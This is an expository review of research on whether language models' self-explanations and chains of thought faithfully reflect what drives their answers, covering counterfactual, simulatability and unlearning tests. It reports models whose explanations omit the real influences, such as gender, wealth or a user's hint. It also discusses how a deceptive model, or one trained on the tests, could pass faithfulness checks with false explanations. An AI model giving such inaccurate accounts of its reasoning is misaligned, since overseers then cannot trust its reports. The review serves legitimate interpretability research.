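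Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that the added words might only shift the model's focus to other words, which then decide the answer. Their automatic check looked for the exact words added, so it could miss an explanation that paraphrased them. An explanation that fails the test is incomplete, but what it includes could still be true.

Their other test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. Up to 14% of explanations failed on one dataset and up to 40% on another. The insertion test showed no such gap on the same two datasets, so Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap to the rules for building the new inputs, because those rules differ from task to task.

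Whether a reason is sufficient to explain an output depends on which other inputs are considered. "His blood pressure is above 160" might be sufficient to explain a high risk rating among smokers over fifty but not among all adults. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. They therefore have the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, and measure whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the output. The explanations they tested were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

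### Asking what would flip the answer

A doctor could also ask the heart-disease model what would have to change in the patient's record for it to rate the patient as low-risk. The record with those changes is a counterfactual input. The explanation is valid if the model rates that record as low-risk in a new conversation.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects a candidate for a software job. When asked for a minimal edit to the CV that would make it accept the candidate, the model changes the biology degree to one in computer science. It then accepts the edited CV in a new conversation. The conversation has to be new because the model might otherwise accept the candidate only because the user has just asked for that result.

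*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports many failures, including one on a school maths problem. In the problem, someone pours jelly beans into a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22. When the researchers gave the model this revised problem, it answered 26 rather than 25.

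A small edit would have worked, since changing the first weight to 3.5 makes the final weight 2(3 × 3.5 + 2) = 25. But on these maths problems, most of the seven models Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time. The figure rose a lot when the models could still see the earlier conversation, even though that conversation doesn't affect the right answer.

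### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

An edit to the input can flip a model's answer and still reveal little about its reasoning. Suppose a model rates a patient high-risk and says it would have rated him low-risk if he were decades younger with perfect blood pressure and cholesterol. Almost any model would rate that record low-risk, however it reasons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A doctor learns more from the smallest edit that changes the rating.

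Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to check whether an edit is the smallest. They reduced the task of predicting heart disease to four features (age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol) and asked each model about all 1,936 combinations of values. They did the same for house prices and for incomes. They therefore knew exactly where each model's answers changed, and could calculate how far its suggested edit overshot:

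excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original record, x′ is the model's edited version, x* is the nearest record that flips the model's answer, and a distance of 1 is the full span of the dataset.

When the researchers asked for any edit that would flip the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But on the heart disease data, its edits overshot by 0.50 on average, or half the data's span. In 34% of cases it chose the record with every value at its maximum or every value at its minimum. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, o3's edits became tiny and only about 40% of them flipped the answer. No model found the smallest working edit more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

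Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. At least the models trained to reason at length could compare distances, since o3 always picked the nearest of four records. Unstable answers weren't the main problem either, since 91.4% of a Llama model's failed edits on the income task failed under all 50 wordings the researchers tried. The most likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of thought by a DeepSeek model, the researchers found references to an external model's decision boundary, but no discussion of whether DeepSeek's own answer would change. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

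Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models are better at editing an input to change their own answer. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and a model's general ability, but their task was harder because the edit also had to be as small as possible. A larger model may be able to flip its verdict on a film by replacing "terrible" with "great" but fail to find a smaller change that would have been enough.

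Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more often changed words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but fewer of them flipped the answer. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

As a simple remedy, Randl and colleagues suggest having the model propose many edits and keeping one that works. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of working, five attempts give about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). This is a good way to find out what changes a model's answer, but it no longer requires the model to have any information about itself. Another model, or the doctor, could propose the edits just as well, because the evidence comes from testing them.

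### Outputs compared with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. A model could use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and its answers and explanations could still agree because it learned from people whose answers and explanations usually do. A deceptive model could also keep its outputs consistent on purpose. They conclude that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that for now "self-consistency is all we can get".

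Several tests run on the same 11 models and five tasks gave widely different results. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that two tests disagreed on about half of the explanations they checked. Part of that disagreement may come from the cutoff. The researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on one test as faithful, so if the other test passed three quarters of the explanations, the two would have had to disagree on at least half. Even so, a doctor who relied on one test could easily have reached a different verdict with the other.

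Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, examines the model's use of the input more closely by comparing how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It estimates contributions to the answer by hiding different combinations of input words and recording how the answer's probability changes, then does the same for the words of the explanation. If the blood pressure contributed most to the rating but hardly at all to the explanation, the score is low. Parcalabescu and Frank still call this a measure of self-consistency. The blood pressure might contribute just as much whether the heart-disease model recalled its rating or calculated it.

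Their argument matters when an explanation makes a claim about the model's internal steps. "A lower blood pressure would have changed the rating" is a claim about inputs and outputs, so comparing outputs is the right way to test it. Even for claims about internal steps, behaviour can sometimes help to decide between two specific hypotheses. It did so when the engineer rewrote the patient's record, because recall and calculation predicted different ratings. The standard tests don't start from a rival hypothesis, so a pass may be equally likely whether the explanation or a rival is true.

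### Assumptions that language models break

Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that tests of faithfulness depend on three assumptions. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It fails partly because a model's answers vary between runs, though comparing probabilities reduces that problem. A worse problem is that different reasoning can lead to the same answers, such as when recall and calculation both give a high rating.

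According to the "prediction assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But language models can react to changes that people consider trivial, such as a missing comma or different capital letters. Even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. If a doctor deletes the blood pressure from a record and the model's rating changes, the model may have reacted to the missing number or to the odd gap it left.

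The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Words often don't contribute independently. Deleting "not" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, but only because "bad" is there. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the input. A model may still call a review positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion. In other cases, a damaged text leads the model to refuse to answer.

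The tests are still useful despite these objections, but they need a control, because the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the words a model named mattered more than other words. Suppose that deleting the named words changes the model's answer 40% of the time. If deleting the same number of other words changes it 35% of the time, the model's account is very weak evidence of which words mattered. If the second figure is 2%, the account is strong evidence.

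### Testing the tests

To learn how often a test is wrong, researchers need explanations that they already know to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by editing what models believe. For a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", they made one version of a model that believes the capital is Berlin and another that believes it is London. Both should answer "No", but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" should be true only of the first.

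They give a test both explanations for the same version of the model and record whether the true one gets the higher score. They call the share of pairs in which it does the test's causal diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

where F is the test and u and v are the two explanations. A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

In another task, the model is asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The normal answer is two. If researchers edit the model so that it treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, the answer is still two, but for different reasons. The other tasks use multi-step reasoning questions and analogies between cities.

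Zaman and Srivastava ran the tests on a Qwen and a Gemma model with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With four tasks and two models, each test has eight scores:

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Explanations after the answer* | | | |
| Insert a word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| See whether the explanation helps an observer predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Compare input contributions (CC-SHAP) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
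| *Reasoning before the answer* | | | |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Reword the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Compare input contributions (CC-SHAP) | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

Most of the averages are close to chance. Rewording was the most reliable, beating chance by a small but statistically significant margin in five of its eight results.

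The test that inserts a word gives only a pass or a fail, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a miss. A random adjective seldom changes the answer, so both explanations usually pass. The zeros therefore show that the test doesn't separate the two explanations, not that it favours the false one. Finer scores help a great deal. When the researchers scored the replacement with dots by the change in the answer's probability, instead of pass or fail, Qwen's result on capital-city questions rose from 0.01 to 0.82.

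The benchmark is reliable only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the supposedly true explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the false one. It nearly always was for the simple factual questions, but less than half the time for the analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogies, so they may reflect failed edits more than CC-SHAP's performance. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves, and the tests generally did worse on explanations that the model wrote.

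Despite these problems, such tests provide the kind of evidence Mayo's standard requires. They give a rough idea of how often a false explanation would do as well as a true one. For small models in 2025, this happened far too often.

### Training models to pass

Developers can train models to produce consistent explanations. Doi and colleagues did this with two models based on Llama 2. They used their measure of influence to find the word in each text that most affected the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. They also trained versions to redact that word or to replace it with one that would flip the answer. For comparison, they trained other versions only to answer the questions correctly.

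These are the percentages of explanations that passed when the larger model judged whether short social media posts were positive or negative:

| Type of explanation | Before training | After training on correct answers | After training on explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the decisive word | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| Redact the decisive word | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Change one word to flip the answer | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 |

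The gain in naming words is larger than it looks, since even the most influential word changed this model's answer only about 30% of the time. Training also carried over between types of explanation. Models trained only to name the decisive word became better at redacting it and at flipping their answers. On one task, however, the larger model became worse at flipping its answers after being trained to flip them.

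Doi and colleagues examined the words in the explanations that passed, to see whether the models had learned to explain themselves or had only picked up a trick for the test. A model that had learned to name words such as "hate" and "can't" in social media posts named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" when it had to identify the topic of a news story. They take this as a sign that it wasn't applying a fixed trick. This is weak evidence, because a person who had never seen the model would also guess that "Iraq" marks a story as world news. The model could have learned a general theory of which words matter to classifiers. Testing this would require training a second model on the same examples and checking whether it could name the first model's decisive words equally well.

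Training can weaken a test even when it improves the explanations. Suppose that true explanations pass a test 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If training teaches the model to write false explanations that pass 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.125. But training may also make more of the explanations true. The pass rate rises in both cases, so researchers would need another test to tell which has happened, one that wasn't used in training and doesn't rely on the same idea. Redacting a word and replacing it, for example, are different tasks, but being able to find the influential word helps a model with both.

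### Failing and passing

Failing some tests counts more heavily against an explanation than failing others. If the heart-disease model predicts that it would give a low rating at a blood pressure of 110, but still rates that record as high-risk, its prediction is false. Failing the deletion test is weaker evidence, because the patient's smoking might have been enough for a high rating without his blood pressure. If the model's explanation omits an inserted word that changed the rating, the explanation is incomplete, and the doctor should check for other omissions.

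Suppose instead that the model says a blood pressure of 120 would have given a low rating, and a test confirms this. The doctor can now rule out any account on which blood pressure didn't affect the rating. But a model that had recalled the textbook case would also pass, since it too would have given a low rating at 120. "It worked out the risk from his blood pressure" is therefore still a how-possibly explanation. The doctor is in much the same position as Hodgkin and Huxley with their recordings of the nerve impulse.

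## Explanations that predict what a model will do

A doctor who changes the blood pressure in one patient's record and gets a new rating from the model has checked one prediction. Researchers can check thousands by changing many inputs, recording the model's answers and comparing them with what its explanations would lead a reader to expect. They can test whether the explanations mention what affects the answers, or whether the explanations help someone predict the answers.

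### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages but never their genders.

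Matton and colleagues look for such cases systematically:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the change shifts them.
4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they credit each concept with influencing the answer.

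The causal effect of a concept C on the answers to a question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

where Y is the answer, c′ is a new value of the concept, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the distributions are the same. Swapping the genders in the nurse question moves the two candidates' probabilities from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the effect is

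0.70 ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

A concept's implied effect is how often the explanations credit it, which is zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured and implied effects. It is high if the explanations mostly credit the concepts that matter most.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates an effect partly from the answers to that question and partly from the effects of similar concepts in other questions. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender matters a lot in most hiring questions, the Bayesian model raises a surprisingly small estimate for one question. The researchers estimate the correlations in a similar way.

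They tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 questions about patients from medical licensing exams. These are the faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

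The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. Asked which man is generally incompetent, the models nearly always answered that it was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help.

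So GPT-4o declined to choose at least partly because the question mentioned wealth, though its explanations gave only the question's ambiguity as the reason. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid answering potentially harmful questions. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid an actual bias. An employer might reasonably worry more about GPT-3.5, even though it had the higher score.

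One of the medical questions was about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused to eat. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which affected its answers more than any other concept (0.32). They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Scores for single questions can be misleading. On the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost nothing for the explanations to correlate with. Claude still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, and most of that score probably came from the other questions.

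Newer models also leave out important influences. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three facts about each client that most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed each of the client's 18 facts in turn. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed fact changed the choice more often than the weakest of the three named ones. This comparison is harsh because it sets the most influential of fifteen unnamed facts against the least influential of three named ones, with only three trials for each fact. But the models' rankings of their three facts also agreed only loosely with the measured effects (average correlation 0.35).

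### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A list of influences doesn't show how they combine or in which direction each one shifts the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore start *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, a property researchers call simulatability.

The observer is another language model, called the predictor. It sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related question. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

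NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.81. The gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.25, so the NSG is 0.24, meaning the explanations removed 24% of the predictor's errors. The same six-point rise from 0.50 would remove only 12%. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

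The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average across five predictors, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The smallest models did worst, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

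NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the self-driving-car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%, meaning an observer would have predicted the model's behavior better without them.

The explanations also reduced a common error, in which the predictors predicted a change of answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. A confident explanation might help simply by suggesting that the answer is settled, even if its reasons are wrong. Better predictors made this error less often and gained less from the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, which works out to an NSG of about 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B.

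### When an explanation misleads every predictor

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The label is a little strong, because some predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation.

One example is a dilemma about a car whose brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped everyone's gender, the model chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, but the explanation did not mention gender.

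Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. Chance is less likely here because Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help a predictor merely because it contains sensible remarks about the subject. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These are the NSGs for the three best models in each family:

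| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence of privileged access. However, the other models' explanations helped about nine tenths as much, so most of what helped the predictors was available without access to the predicted model's internals.

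The remaining tenth is real, and one case shows where it can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for two years at most, while Claude's emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the related question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read that model's explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

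That doesn't require either model to have observed its own reasoning. GPT-5.2 may have a general tendency to treat new employees as likely to leave, which would shape both its answers and its explanations of them. Mayne and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, since knowing something about its own abilities helps a model plan a long task.

The outsiders were also at a disadvantage, because each explained its own answer without seeing how the model being predicted had answered any other question. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, by contrast, the outsider had trained on thousands of facts about the other model's behaviour. A tougher test of self-explanations would show an outsider many of GPT-5.2's answers, ask it to explain them, and check whether GPT-5.2's own explanations still predicted its behaviour better.

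### Choosing the related questions

An explanation's score depends heavily on which related questions the researchers choose. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The researchers then ask a question from an earlier study of simulatability: does a pea weigh the same as a dollar bill? The explanation makes the model's method clear, but nobody can predict the model's answer without knowing what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong prediction wouldn't mean the explanation was bad.

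To avoid this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. The NSG of one Qwen model fell steadily as the researchers raised this limit to five. A score therefore applies to inputs about as similar as those in the test.

Using real records also avoids impossible combinations. When the researchers applied Matton and colleagues' method to a breast cancer dataset, changing only the patient's age produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer to such a record may be weak evidence of how it treats real patients.

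The two methods can also rank models differently on faithfulness. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) applied both to three models on social bias questions. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest correlation between measured and implied effects (0.78) but the lowest NSG (0.01), while Gemma-4-12B had the lowest correlation (0.62) but the highest NSG (0.10). The intervals are wide, so this could be chance. But an explanation can also credit the right concepts without making clear which way they push the answer. It would then score well on the correlation but be useless for prediction.

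Luo and colleagues also tested questions on which a user's hint had changed the model's answer. The explanations seldom mentioned the hint, and the NSG was negative for both models tested. The researchers' remedy is to delete everything from the question that the explanation didn't cite as a reason, then ask the model again. For the nurse question, this would remove the candidates' genders. The remedy changes the model's decision to match its explanation, without changing how the model explains its decisions. It raised the NSG from −0.08 to 0.21 for one model and from −0.19 to 0.13 for the other.

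Language models used as predictors may do the task themselves instead of relying on the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of those outputs were mistakes, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, and explanations added little. They seem to have mostly done the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. NSG subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without the explanation, so this success wouldn't raise the explanation's score. But a good explanation will look worthless if the predictor ignores it.

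### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still not be sufficient to account for the answer. For highlighted words, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard measure of sufficiency as

s(x) − s(x_R)

where s(x) is the score the model gives its original answer on the full input, and s(x_R) is the score when only the highlighted words remain. If the heart-disease model gives "high" a probability of 0.90 on the full record and 0.85 on the blood pressure alone, the difference is only 0.05, so the blood pressure is nearly sufficient.

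An explanation in ordinary sentences doesn't pick out a part of the input, so researchers can't test it by keeping only that part. Nguyen and colleagues instead have the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, then compare its answers to those inputs with its original answer. For example, suppose the heart-disease model rates a man high-risk "because his blood pressure is high". It might then write a record for a 25-year-old non-smoker with a pressure of 165. If it rates him low-risk, the explanation left out something that mattered, such as age or smoking.

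The test favors the model, which chooses the inputs used to judge its own explanation, so the generally poor results are more informative. They are consistent with the NSG results, in which even the best explanations left nearly two thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected. Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could use the model's activations at the final token to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest, which might help developers flag the poor ones.

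### From prediction to explanation

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the nerve impulse without establishing a mechanism. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. A model's self-explanations could predict its answers in the same way. If the model's general views about employees, for example, shape both its explanations and its answers, the explanations will predict the answers even if nothing in them comes from the process that produced a particular answer.

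*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) raises a similar problem about language models that explain people's choices. A system that combined a good predictor with a persuasive narrator could predict choices correctly and give convincing reasons for them without having found out why people made them. Wang asks researchers to name rival hypotheses like this one and show that their evidence rules them out. The comparison with other models' explanations rules out the hypothesis that any sensible explanation would help equally, but it doesn't rule out the barometer.

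The best reply comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which argues that explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, the point of an explanation is to get such predictions right. The barometer fails as an explanation because its predictions break down when someone interferes with it. For example, pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm.

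For Woodward, an intervention on X to test whether X affects Y must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, if at all, and be uncorrelated with anything else that affects Y. Moving a barometer's needle by hand to see whether it affects the storm meets these conditions. A weather front that moves the needle does not, because it also brings the storm by another route.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests a model's answers on pairs of records that come from natural variation in data. Replacing one record with the other is an intervention on the record as a whole. The researchers choose which record to enter, the model's weights stay the same, and the model has no other information about the patient, so the replacement can change the answer only through the text, apart from random variation between runs. Natural variation usually isn't an intervention when the question is about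 the patients. If smokers in a hospital's records also tend to be older, for example, comparing a smoker with a non-smoker doesn't isolate the effect of smoking on the heart.

Comparisons used to test an explanation often change more than one feature at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White executive who had never married earned over $50,000, and cited her occupation as the main reason. It then gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it seems to have left out something that mattered, but this pair of records can't show which, because both differed.

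Related features also tend to vary together in natural data. Suppose that pay and seniority rise or fall together in 95% of the pairs in which either changes, and that a model uses only pay. An explanation that wrongly credits seniority would still predict the model's answers almost as well as the true one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need records such as an executive on a very low salary, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* excludes as unrealistic. Excluding such records makes sense when the aim is to predict ordinary cases, but they are much more informative about what the answer depends on, just as holding a neuron's voltage fixed was. Researchers with both aims would have to run both kinds of test, and check that the model isn't just reacting to the strangeness of the unusual records.

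Woodward requires a dependence to hold under some range of interventions, not under every possible change. An explanation that keeps predicting correctly when researchers change features separately and together therefore counts as a how-actually explanation of the way the answers depend on the input, within the range tested. But "It worked out the risk from his blood pressure" is a claim about a step between the record and the rating, so to test it by Woodward's standard, researchers have to change that step and leave the record alone.

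## Written reasoning as a cause of the answer

Researchers can delete or alter one sentence of a chain of thought, leave the patient's record and the question unchanged, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer causally depends on that sentence, making it a load-bearing step.

### Dependence and truth

A model's answer can depend on a written reasoning step that is false. Suppose a model is rating a patient's risk of heart disease, and a doctor's note hints that the rating should be high. The model writes, "Going only by the figures in his record, his age and smoking put him at high risk", and then answers "high". If deleting that sentence changes the answer to "low", the rating depends on it. But if the model would not have written the sentence without the hint, the sentence is false, because the hint also influenced the rating.

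A written step can also describe the model's reasoning accurately even if the answer doesn't depend on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the square root of 144 and writes "144 = 12 × 12". If someone deletes that step, the model still answers 12, so it didn't need the written step. But it may still have recalled that 12 × 12 is 144, in which case the step describes what happened in the network.

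Mayne and colleagues call these two properties causal and explanatory faithfulness, and their work on predicting a model's answers measured only the explanatory kind. Other researchers use "faithfulness" for dependence alone. *LIFT* (2025), for example, scores a step rᵢ by how much less probable the answer becomes when researchers replace that step:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r is the original reasoning, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with step i changed. The false sentence about the patient's figures would get a high score.

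The two properties also vary separately in experiments. Reasoning is commonly judged an afterthought if the model gives the same answer with and without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that this happened mostly on questions where the model already strongly favoured an answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its preference was weak.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

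The standard tests of whether an answer depends on the written reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues. They cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stopped changing by the second sentence, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest. In other tests, they added a mistake to a step or reworded the reasoning. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

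Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at what that variation depends on. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The corruption might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, point out the error and fix it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, in per cent:

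| Questions | Accuracy without corruption | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Only the last column is reliable. Another language model sorted the continuations, and the share of surviving answers it attributed to ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four wordings of its instructions.

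Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning as tasks get harder for the model. The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the maths questions got numerical errors and the others got misleading statements. When Jia and Mu used numerical errors on harder arithmetic problems too, the model followed 64.5% of them, so difficulty clearly matters. But on those problems and two similar kinds, it followed misleading statements only 19% to 24% of the time. The type of error therefore seems to matter more than Jia and Mu allow.

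A model may rely on its written reasoning and still give the same answer after a step is corrupted. If it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the corrupted step has affected its reasoning. It can also use the original question to redo a calculation that it would otherwise have taken from its own text. Barez and colleagues add that a changed answer can mislead too, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write and may just confuse it.

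### Removing the knowledge instead of the words

If researchers delete "Paris is in France" from a chain of thought, the model can still supply the fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the fact from the weights. They trained a copy of the model until one sentence from the original reasoning became much less likely, while checking that the copy's other answers and general abilities stayed almost the same. Then they had the copy answer the original question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as a faithful step.

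On a set of school science questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer of a small Llama model in 64.4% of cases, compared with 31.1% when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text. The order sometimes reversed, as with Microsoft's Phi-3 on questions that need several facts, where unlearning changed the answer in 22.2% of cases and inserted mistakes changed it in 49.7%.

Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation may be false, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

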